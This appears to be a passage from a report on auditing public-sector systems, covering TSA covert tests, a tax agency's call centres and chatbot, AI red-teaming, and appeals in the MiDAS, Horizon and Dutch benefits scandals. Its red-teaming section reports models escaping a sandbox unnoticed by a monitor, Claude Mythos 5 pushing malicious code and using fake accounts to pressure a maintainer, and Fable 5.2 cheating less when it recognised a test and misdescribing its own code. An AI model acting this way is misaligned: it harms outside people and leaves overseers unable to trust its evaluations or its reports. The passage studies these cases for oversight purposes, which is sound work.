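The most useful part of GAO's review compares results from two groups that ran the same test scenarios: staff at each airport and visiting teams organised by headquarters. GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. For checked baggage, the two groups' results agreed closely enough to meet TSA's standard. At passenger checkpoints, the visiting teams found lower detection rates in all three six-month periods, and the gap exceeded what TSA allowed.

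GAO's auditors saw some likely reasons why the airports' own tests gave higher detection rates. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. Yet TSA reported the airports' rates to the Office of Management and Budget every quarter as a measure of performance.

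An agency that tests itself can make the same comparison cheaply by having outsiders repeat a small share of the tests. If the outsiders get worse results, the agency should trust those results over its own.

### Airport screening, 2009 to 2026

TSA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, whose inspector general runs separate covert tests. John Roth, then the inspector general, described the 2015 round to senators in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (Roth, 2015). Auditors with no special training tested checkpoints at eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners. The body scanners use software that draws a box around anything unusual on a generic outline of the passenger, and a screener has to find out what it is. The auditors tested this whole process in real conditions and found failures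 in technology, procedures and human performance, with consistent results at every airport.

The failure rate is secret. *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (DHS OIG, 2015), the inspector general's official summary, withholds even the number of tests. ABC News reported that screeners had failed 95 per cent of the time, according to Good Morning America. Two years later, a source told ABC that the rate was around 80 per cent, according to International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. Neither figure is official, and the improvement may be partly due to different test scenarios.

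| Year of report | What the auditors tested | What the inspector general said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | An earlier generation of body scanners | Significant vulnerabilities |
| 2012 | Access to secure areas | Significant vulnerabilities |
| 2014 | Checked baggage | No improvement since a 2009 report, despite $550 million of investment |
| 2015 | Passenger checkpoints | Consistent failures at eight airports; one recommendation |
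| 2017 | Passenger checkpoints | Weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures; eight recommendations |
| 2022 | Checked baggage | Vulnerabilities "continue to exist"; three recommendations |

The retests are the most informative part of this record. In 2015, within a day of seeing preliminary results, the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered a plan to correct the problems, and TSA later opened a training academy. But DHS OIG (2017) still found weaknesses at checkpoints, and *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (DHS OIG, 2022) reported on much the same problem as the office had in 2009 and 2014. Without the retests, TSA could have cited its new training and equipment as evidence that it had solved the problem.

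The latest round of covert tests went worse. In 2025 Homeland Security began letting airline passengers keep their shoes on. The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, sent the secretary an urgent letter about a finding from the tests on 26 August 2025, according to a senator's statement on Capitol Releases. The tests reportedly showed that the scanners could not screen shoes effectively (CBS News, *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*). The department classified a key finding as top secret and allowed 13 people to see it, none of them TSA leaders. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that Cuffari issued the full report on 1 November and had received no formal response by early March 2026, though one was due within 90 days.

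Spokespeople for the department and TSA disputed this account, saying the agencies had taken all the recommended steps. They cited more than 1,000 red-team tests as evidence that the shoe policy was safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. Cuffari wrote that he had seen no evidence of the steps. The tests would be reassuring only if testers had tried to get threats through in shoes and screeners hadn't known about the tests in advance. Agencies have good reason to keep the details of a security weakness from the public, but no obvious reason to keep them from the people who have to fix it.

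### Canada's tax questions

Staged cases can also test whether an agency gives people correct information. Between February and May 2025, auditors called the Canada Revenue Agency 167 times and asked up to five general tax questions per call. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, reports that staff answered accurately 17 per cent of the time on individual taxes, 56 per cent on benefits and 54 per cent on business taxes.

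The agency had reported accuracy and quality rates of over 87 per cent since 2019. Its evaluators listened to more than 132,000 calls in the 2024–25 fiscal year, but in one case they rated a call accurate after checking only one of the answers, and the others were wrong. Accuracy and completeness counted for 9 per cent of a staff member's performance score, while keeping to schedule and handling calls quickly counted for 45 per cent.

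Staff gave wrong answers to 83 per cent of the staged calls about individual taxes. This rate can't be applied to all callers, because the auditors asked only general questions, which make up about a fifth of real calls. The auditors also listened to 153 recorded calls, chosen to be representative. On individual taxes, staff were accurate on 93 per cent of questions about a caller's own account and 50 per cent of general ones. If a fifth of those calls were general, overall accuracy would be about 84 per cent (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 93). It would be about 78 per cent if accuracy on the general calls were 17 per cent, as in the staged calls. The staged calls therefore revealed a serious weakness that the average hid, while the recordings gave a better idea of how often callers ran into it.

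The auditors put six questions to the agency's chatbot, Charlie, two from each area. It got two right, while other publicly available AI tools got five right. With so few questions, Charlie's score is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 4 to 78 per cent. Internal testing had at one point shown that Charlie met a 70 per cent accuracy threshold, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025). A chatbot that was right 70 per cent of the time would score two or lower in about 7 per cent of such tests, so the audit gives some reason to doubt the internal figure but doesn't disprove it.

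CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) notes that Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, followed fixed rules when the auditors tested it. The agency told a parliamentary committee in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (Canada Revenue Agency, 2025) that a generative version would draw on over 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000. It launched this version in November 2025 and said it had been about 90 per cent accurate in tests before release. The agency also said it could not confirm accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction. This is wrong, because a random sample of 300 answers would measure an accuracy of 90 per cent to within about three and a half percentage points.

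Outsiders can run a test like this without the agency's permission if the chatbot is public, as journalists did with New York City's chatbot for businesses.

### Red-teaming language models

Charlie's old version could give only the answers its designers had written. A language model can answer the same question in many ways, and if it works as an agent, it can also search records, send messages or run code. People can't write enough test cases by hand to cover all this, so developers increasingly use other models to write them. An auditing agent is a language model told to look for misbehaviour in another model. It typically invents a situation, plays the user, adapts to the replies and passes the transcript to a third model to judge. OpenAI uses such agents alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly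 detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Auditing agents can cover thousands of situations, but people still have to check the automated graders, which can be difficult. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating on programming tasks, and the graders flagged some solutions that looked honest. The researcher at first suspected bugs in the graders, but the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. Someone who read only the model's explanations would have overruled a correct grader.

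A vendor's red team usually tests the model, but an agency has to test the whole deployment. That includes the agency's instructions to the model, the documents and tools the model can use, any software that monitors it and the staff who act on its output. A model that refuses to disclose personal data in a conversation might still copy the data into a letter if the agency has connected the model to the wrong database. Roth's auditors tested an entire checkpoint instead of the scanner alone for the same reason.

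Government institutes can run some tests that an ordinary agency can't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release and shares its findings with developers, according to a UK government factsheet. Developers sometimes give it versions with the safeguards switched off, so it can test what a model could do if someone bypassed them. But a benefits office can't assume that the institute has examined the chatbot on the office's website.

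The institute's red team took minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for a later generation, the UK government announced in December 2025. The team could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

In a 2026 experiment, AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while monitoring software checked their actions but not their written reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of attempts by an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped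 unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Red teams can also cause harm. In July 2026 AISI discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with its usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the task in ways that affected outside people or organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, and it has since tightened its security. An agency that tests an AI agent should connect it to copies of its databases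 and email system, not the live ones.

### When a model suspects a test

Language models can detect signs of a test, as Volkswagen's engine software and TSA's screeners did. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's account of AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

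A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. To find cases where suspicion affects behaviour, Anthropic's investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts met this standard, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic has published little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

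Other experiments have measured the effect, and its direction varies. In peralice's test, Fable 5.2 had an opportunity to cheat and did so in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The researcher tried this in only one environment and calls the work very tentative, but such a large drop means that a test Fable 5.2 recognises could seriously understate how often it cheats.

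OpenAI found the opposite bias when it compared safety tests with similar situations in real use. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was false. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. A benefits assistant that thinks it is in a test of fraud detection might therefore turn away a genuine claimant whom it would normally help. Since the bias can go either way, an agency can't correct for it by subtracting a few points from a vendor's score.

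Even experts with full transcripts can disagree about why a model behaved well. When researchers re-examined the July incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test.

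Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones, even if a vendor argues that its model misbehaved only because it believed nobody real was involved. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the incident and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because a model that can talk itself into believing that real people are simulated could do the same once deployed.

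The risk that a system will recognize a staged case mainly concerns language models. Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, could not distinguish a staged application from a real one with the same facts, though the staff who used it might have been able to.

### Real cases and live records

Agencies can make staged cases harder to recognise by building them from real ones. Testers take a closed file, replace the identifying details, change the fact they want to test and submit it through the ordinary channel. Any tools the model uses should return realistic data, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. AISI took a similar approach in RealityTest, a June 2026 benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI, by basing the questions on how real users ask. A capable model may still notice something the testers missed.

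The agency can also compare test results with a random audit of live records, if its vendor contract gives it access to the logs. Suppose an assistant must refer claimants to a human whenever they mention a serious illness. It does so in 196 of 200 staged conversations (98 per cent) but only 176 of 200 real ones (88 per cent). A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance. The assistant may be recognising the tests, or the staged claimants may describe their illnesses more clearly than real people do. In either case, the agency should act on the lower figure and rewrite its tests.

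Some failures are too rare to appear in any sample of live records, and these are often the reason for hiring a red team. For these, the agency can run the same case in several versions, some more obviously artificial than others. If the model behaves better in the more obviously artificial versions, its good results are unreliable. If its behaviour stays the same, that is mildly reassuring, though the model may have recognised every version as a test.

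### Why a clean result gives no error rate

A red team's 300 unsuccessful attempts can't set an upper limit on the error rate, as a random audit of 300 cases could, because the team chose its attempts instead of drawing them at random from the cases the system will meet. The attempts are often variations on a few ideas, so the 300 may amount to far fewer independent tests. Nobody has a list of all possible attacks to sample from, and a real attacker will look for one that the team didn't try.

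A clean result also depends on how long the team tried. AISI's red team got around some models' safety rules only after several hours, and would have reported a clean result for those models if it had stopped after one. So a red team should report how many hours it spent, which methods it tried, what access it had and which version of the system it tested. The team has to repeat the test if the vendor updates the model or the agency connects it to a new database.

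## Using complaints, appeals, incident reports and whistleblowers

Pilots, random audits and red teams find failures only where somebody looks. The people a system harms may notice its failures without looking for them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named the two approaches "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight, terms political scientists still use. In police patrol oversight, overseers look for violations on their own initiative, for example by reading documents, commissioning studies or holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides). In fire alarm oversight, the legislature gives citizens and interest groups the means to monitor an agency and raise the alarm themselves.

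McCubbins and Schwartz were defending the US Congress against the charge that it neglected supervision. They argued that patrols spend much of their time on conduct that hurts nobody, while an alarm directs attention to conduct that somebody minds. The argument is good if people who are harmed can raise an alarm and someone responds, but both conditions are often in doubt with automated decisions.

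### How 4,000 wrong decisions become 48 appeals

For a complaint to reveal a problem with an AI system, the person affected has to know that the system was involved, be able to tell that the result is wrong, and have the time and money to object. Someone then has to add up the cases. In an invented example, a benefits office's software wrongly refuses benefits to 4,000 people in a year.

| Stage | Share who get this far from the stage before | People left |
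|---|---|---|
| Receive a wrong refusal | | 4,000 |
| Read the letter | 80% | 3,200 |
| Can tell that the refusal is wrong | 30% | 960 |
| Object before the deadline | 25% | 240 |
| Go on to a tribunal after the office settles or rejects the rest | 20% | 48 |
| Know that software was involved and mention it | 25% | 12 |

None of these shares is extreme, but together they mean that only 1.2 per cent of the wrong decisions reach a tribunal, or four appeals at each of 12 hearing offices. Suppose judges usually overturn 30 per cent of the agency's decisions, but at each office they now overturn three of the four. At a single office, a result at least that bad would arise by chance about one time in 12, so no judge has much reason to suspect the software. Nationally, judges have overturned 36 of 48 decisions, and the odds against that happening by chance are billions to one. Someone who combined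 the offices' results in a spreadsheet could find the fault, even though nearly 99 per cent of the people it harmed never reached a tribunal.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 to find and punish benefit fraud. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, if an employer reported a claimant's pay for a quarter without weekly figures, MiDAS spread the total evenly over 13 weeks. A claimant who had drawn benefits in that quarter could then appear to have hidden earnings. Robodebt similarly spread annual pay over fortnights.

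MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. If she chose "I needed the money" for the second question, MiDAS recorded fraud, even if she had answered no to the first. It did the same if she failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Fraud under Michigan law requires intent, which MiDAS had no way to establish. The penalty was four times the overpayment for sums of $500 or more. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, got a bill for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380 because she had not replied.

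MiDAS used if-then rules, not machine learning, and staff applied the same rules when they made the decision. A contractor had recommended the automation partly to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud".

Many people had little chance to object. The agency reviewed claims up to six years old and put many of its questionnaires in online accounts that former claimants had no reason to open. Its email asking them to check the account did not mention fraud. Teddy Broe, whose allegations appear in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), had stopped using his account. The agency seized his tax refunds and at first rejected his appeal as too late, then decided in his favour and returned the money.

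The state later re-examined every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results, which are a real example of the funnel.

| Fraud findings | Cases | Reversed in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved through appeals | 4,955 | Not included |
| Not appealed, decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
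| Not appealed, begun by computer and referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

About 7 per cent of the cases had gone through appeals, and roughly 44,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed were wrong. Most of these people had been overpaid but had not intended to deceive anyone, so they should not have been penalised even where they owed the money back. Others had not earned the wages in the weeks they claimed. In an earlier batch of 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement, 72 per cent concerned averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

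The agency missed the signal in its own appeal results. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reports that, according to a state audit, judges upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that came before them. They reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Deb Fragel, an advocate who attended the hearings, told the station that she and others had been trying to tell the agency this "the whole time".

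Claimants sued in federal court that April, and in August the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings. Local reporters and a congressman, Sander Levin, then pressed it to revisit old cases. In December 2016 the first part of the review showed that 93 per cent of the findings it covered were wrong, and Levin called for a review of all of them, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Two months later, the agency agreed to the wider review in a settlement.

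Compensation took longer. A federal judge refused to let claimants sue as a class, because some had never seen a notice while others had logged in repeatedly, and only some had been harmed by the averaging of their wages. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that two supervisors were immune from the claims of the four people left in the case. The opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw), lists five successive ways to challenge a fraud finding, starting with a request for the agency to reconsider and ending with an appeal to a state court. The court counted these in the supervisors' favour, although few people had used them.

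A separate case in the state courts ended in a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, which a judge approved in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). People whose money the agency first took before 9 March 2015 could not join (State of Michigan, 2022, *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud*).

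### The Post Office's Horizon accounts

Horizon was an accounting system with no AI that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office. The Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. By 2015, around 1,000 innocent subpostmasters had been convicted, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the public inquiry, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal.

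An early warning about Horizon came from the Post Office's dispute with Julie Wolstenholme, who had run a branch in Lancashire. An expert working for both sides examined her calls to the helpline and concluded in 2004 that most of them concerned faults in the system. The Post Office settled, so no court ruled on his findings. In 2007 it took a similar dispute to trial against Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer in court and no expert evidence of a fault. He lost and had to pay about £321,000 in costs, which gave other subpostmasters good reason to fear going to court.

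Subpostmasters also had trouble finding each other. Many recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. They found each other more easily after the trade magazine Computer Weekly published seven of their stories in 2009 and one of them, Alan Bates, helped to organise a campaign. In 2015 Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC that the company's staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

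The consequences are still unfolding. The Post Office and the government had paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people when the Post Office published *We apologise unreservedly*. *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) said in July that the remaining five volumes of his report were still some months away. That month, reviewers had not finished examining about 100 prosecutions that the benefits department had brought against subpostmasters, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

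### When courts presume that the computer works

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that section in 1999, leaving the presumption in its place (SCL, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, 2025).

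The presumption that computers work correctly saves time, because without it a prosecutor might have to call an engineer to vouch for every breathalyser and telephone bill. Mason (2025) notes in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that the presumption can be rebutted. But a subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault to rebut it, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs.

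The law does not appear to have changed. The Ministry of Justice asked for views between January and April 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In September 2026 the page was still labelled "closed", a label British departments normally replace when they publish an outcome. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, told the ministry that both the presumption and the old section 69 were outdated. Courts now deal with learned models whose outputs are only probable, so a computer can be "working correctly" and still give the wrong answer. A workable compromise might keep the presumption for routine records, but require a party to disclose contested software's known faults, error rates and logs before relying on it.

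### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether they qualified. From 2013 to 2019 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with high scores. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had unlawfully used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator.

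Human decisions and ordinary rules caused much of the harm. Officials suspected whole childcare agencies of fraud and stopped the benefits of parents who used them. The tax office also read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share might have to repay the whole year's benefit. It often did not tell parents which document was missing. Tens of thousands of families fell into debt.

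The warnings were clear by 2017. In March an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised that the tax office had wronged parents at one agency and should compensate them. The office paid no compensation in response, and her memo became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a critical report about 232 families in the same affair and also recommended compensation.

Appeals did not help most parents, because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. A precedent in the agency's favour gave lower courts a reason to reject similar cases. The appeals also could not have exposed the model, because parents were disputing invoices and repayments and didn't know that a risk score might have started the check. A parents' lawyer, two members of parliament and reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws exposed the wider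 pattern. A parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020 as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), and the government resigned the next month.

### Why the cases did not add up

An agency's lawyers may concede strong cases simply because fighting them costs more than paying. But if they concede only the strong ones, the published record becomes misleading. Suppose 100 people appeal, and the agency concedes 90 cases before a hearing and wins eight of the other ten. Its success rate in court is 80 per cent, although 92 of the 100 appellants were right. The Australian government tried something similar in Masterton's Robodebt case. An agency can settle with a claimant and still investigate, provided each concession triggers a search for other cases with the same fault.

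The burden of proof has a similar effect. MiDAS could require a worker to explain a week's wages from six years earlier, and Dutch parents had to reconstruct years of childcare payments. People who can't find a document lose, and their losses then seem to show that the system was right. The party with the better records should generally have to produce them first. For an automated decision, that party is nearly always the agency, which can print the inputs and the rule in seconds.

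### Making it easier to raise an alarm

The decision letter is the easiest place to start. It should identify the system, facts and rule behind the result and explain the quickest way to dispute them. Many claimants in Michigan could have seen the mistake if the agency had explained in one sentence of its letters that it had spread a quarter's pay over 13 weeks. Instead, the agency sent separate notices about the overpayment and the fraud, which had the same title and form number and didn't refer to each other. According to the case summary on Justia, one claimant said he discovered his fraud penalties only when he phoned about the overpayment, and the agency then rejected his appeal as late.

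*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes European Union guidelines from 2019 that call for explanations adapted to the person concerned and for accessible redress. People can't use an explanation they never receive, so an agency that gets no reply should try to reach them through a second channel. Michigan's examiners reopened the findings that rested only on a missing reply and overturned every one.

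Staff often see a fault before the public does. A caseworker may correct a summary that has the wrong date of birth and move on, so that the next office meets the same fault afresh. Most large agencies already have forms for reporting incidents, but a search for AI faults will find little if the form has no place to record them, as with the US veterans' health service, whose patient-safety system made no mention of AI. A useful form would have:

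- a question on whether AI was involved, with "don't know" as an option;
- the name and version of the system;
- its output and what the correct output would have been;
- whether anyone acted on the error before a person caught it.

The last item lets staff report near misses, which are more common than harm and easier to admit. Public collections are a poor substitute. The AI Incident Database, for example, covers MiDAS through press articles such as the Detroit Free Press's *Thousands of unemployed in Michigan wrongly accused of fraud can seek cash* (2022), which appeared years after the agency had turned off the automatic findings.

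Staff can tick "yes" only if they know which records AI wrote. PROBabLE Futures, the research project behind the British submission, mentions generative AI that produces witness statements and crime reports. If an officer signs such a report, a defendant may blame the officer's memory for an error that the software introduced. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose on a report that AI helped write it, and to keep the first AI draft. Labelling records this way also lets an agency compare error rates in records written with and without AI, and find every affected file if it later discovers a fault in one version of the software.

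Some faults are visible only to insiders. Roll knew about remote access to Horizon because he had worked on it, and no subpostmaster could have found it in her own accounts. Insiders need protection from dismissal, but Palmen's experience suggests this isn't enough, because she used the proper channel and the people who received her advice could still ignore it. A warning about a system should therefore also go to someone outside the management chain, such as an inspector general, with a deadline for a written reply.

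*Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* argues, however, that external monitoring can make officials worry too much about being investigated. A caseworker with that worry might approve doubtful claims to avoid complaints, or keep quiet about her own mistakes. American aviation deals with this by having pilots send reports to NASA rather than to the regulator. NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. An agency could offer staff similar terms for honest mistakes with AI, while still punishing people who hide them.

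### Counting overturned decisions

For every successful challenge, including cases the agency concedes and those a judge sends back, the agency should record which system made the original decision. It should then sort the challenges by cause, such as a wrong fact, a wrong rule, a missed letter or new evidence. A wrong rule affects everyone the agency applied it to, while a challenge that succeeded because of new evidence may reveal little about the system.

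Judges' written reasons can show where a fault lies when managers won't discuss it. GovTech reported that Michigan officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem in moving old records into MiDAS, but that judges' decisions and internal documents pointed to one.

The agency could also commit in advance to a full investigation if judges overturn an unusually high number of decisions. Suppose judges usually overturn 30 per cent of decisions and hear 20 appeals about a system in a quarter. They would overturn 11 or more by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, so the agency could set the threshold at 11. Michigan's judges rejected more than nine in ten fraud findings, which would have triggered an investigation almost immediately.

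### Whose complaints an agency hears

People who complain tend to be more confident and better educated than people who don't, with more free time and better access to lawyers. An agency that fixes whatever attracts the most complaints may therefore improve service for people who were already doing well. Michelle Davison, a claimant in the Michigan litigation, was living in a homeless shelter. The agency knew from returned mail that a notice had not reached her, and she had given it her new address, but it never resent the fraud questionnaire. She said she learned of the fraud finding when the agency took her tax refund.

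This bias is a strong reason not to use complaints to estimate how often a system is wrong. Even in Michigan, where the appeals correctly indicated a problem, judges declined to uphold 92 per cent of the fraud findings that people appealed, while the later review reversed about 70 per cent of those that nobody had appealed. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the people who appealed probably had stronger cases. A fall in complaints doesn't show that a system is making fewer errors, because people may have given up complaining.

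Complaints can reveal faults even if few people complain. Software applies the same rule to everyone, so a single well-argued appeal can expose an error in thousands of files, including those of people who would never have appealed. Those people benefit only if the agency finds and corrects their cases without waiting to be asked. Complaints are less useful for finding faults in a learned model, which may fail only for people unlike those who complain, or faults such as undelivered letters, which stop people from complaining at all.

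Advocates such as legal aid offices can spot some patterns that no single client can see, for example when 50 clients bring in the same letter. The agency can also use its random audits to ask people who did not object why they didn't. If many say they never saw the letter, the agency cannot use a low number of complaints to judge whether its decisions were right.

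## Investigating from inside: inspectors general

An inspector general can investigate without waiting for a claimant to object or asking managers for permission, which helps when a failure draws no complaint or managers ignore their own staff's warnings. Since 2024, inspectors general at several US departments have reviewed how their agencies use AI. They have found many missing safeguards but have seldom tested whether the AI gives the right answers.

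### What the 1978 Act allows

The Inspector General Act of 1978 sets out the powers of inspectors general, and more than 70 federal bodies now have one. Inspectors general can read nearly all of an agency's records, interview its staff and subpoena documents from outsiders such as a software vendor. Most cannot compel testimony from people who have left the agency, which is a problem if the official who chose an AI system has resigned. The heads of a few departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, can block an investigation for reasons such as national security.

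An inspector general reports to the head of the agency and to Congress, usually in public, and twice a year lists recommendations that the agency has not carried out. If a problem is especially serious, the inspector general can write a letter to the agency head, who has seven days to forward it to Congress. But a department can classify a finding, as Homeland Security did with the airport shoe tests.

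Inspectors general cannot order an agency to repair a system or switch it off. The Act bars them from running the agency's programmes, because an inspector who decided which chatbots doctors could use would later have to judge that decision. But this means an agency can accept a recommendation and then take years to act on it.

### The stages of a review

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, first chooses what to inspect by considering earlier findings, referrals from its own investigators and requests from Congress (TIGTA, 2025). It also considers suggestions from the leaders of the IRS and the Treasury, so the people under inspection have some say in what the inspectors look at.

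The Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) reviewed clinicians' use of chatbots, a case that illustrates the later stages. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) gives the dates.

| Stage | What happens | VA review |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The office sets the scope and starts work | 14 October 2025 |
| Evidence | Inspectors read policies, minutes and messages, and interview leaders | Until 4 February 2026, with a 24-day break for a government shutdown |
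| Early warning, if needed | The office publishes a short memo about an urgent risk | 15 January |
| Analysis | Inspectors compare the evidence with the rules | Finished 5 February |
| Agency's reply | The agency reads a draft and answers each recommendation | 19 May |
| Publication | The report and the reply go to the agency, Congress and the public | 11 June |
| Follow-up | The office checks whether the agency has done what it promised | Agency's target date is April 2027 |

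The report came out more than four months after the analysis ended. Neither chatbot could search the web during the review, but by publication the department said one of them could. AI products change quickly enough that a final report may describe an old version, which makes the early memo especially useful.

### The Veterans Affairs chatbot review

VA lets staff use two general-purpose chatbots with patient information, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician might paste in an appointment transcript and ask for a note. The January memo, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that staff could copy output with errors or omissions into a patient's record or use it in medical decisions.

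VA could not measure how often clinicians did this, so the inspectors looked at its internal message boards. On one board, which had 10,997 active users over 90 days, two employees had built an application for sharing prompts, the instructions people type into a chatbot. The inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts (59 per cent) as clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes. People who share prompts may not be typical users, so the clinical share of all chatbot use may be lower. But the prompts show that staff were using general-purpose tools for clinical work.

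The department already had stricter procedures for very similar software. It was piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. It had classed this tool as high-impact AI, so M-25-21's rules on testing, monitoring and training applied. The chatbots were not classed as high-impact, so a clinician could use one to write the same kind of note without any of these safeguards.

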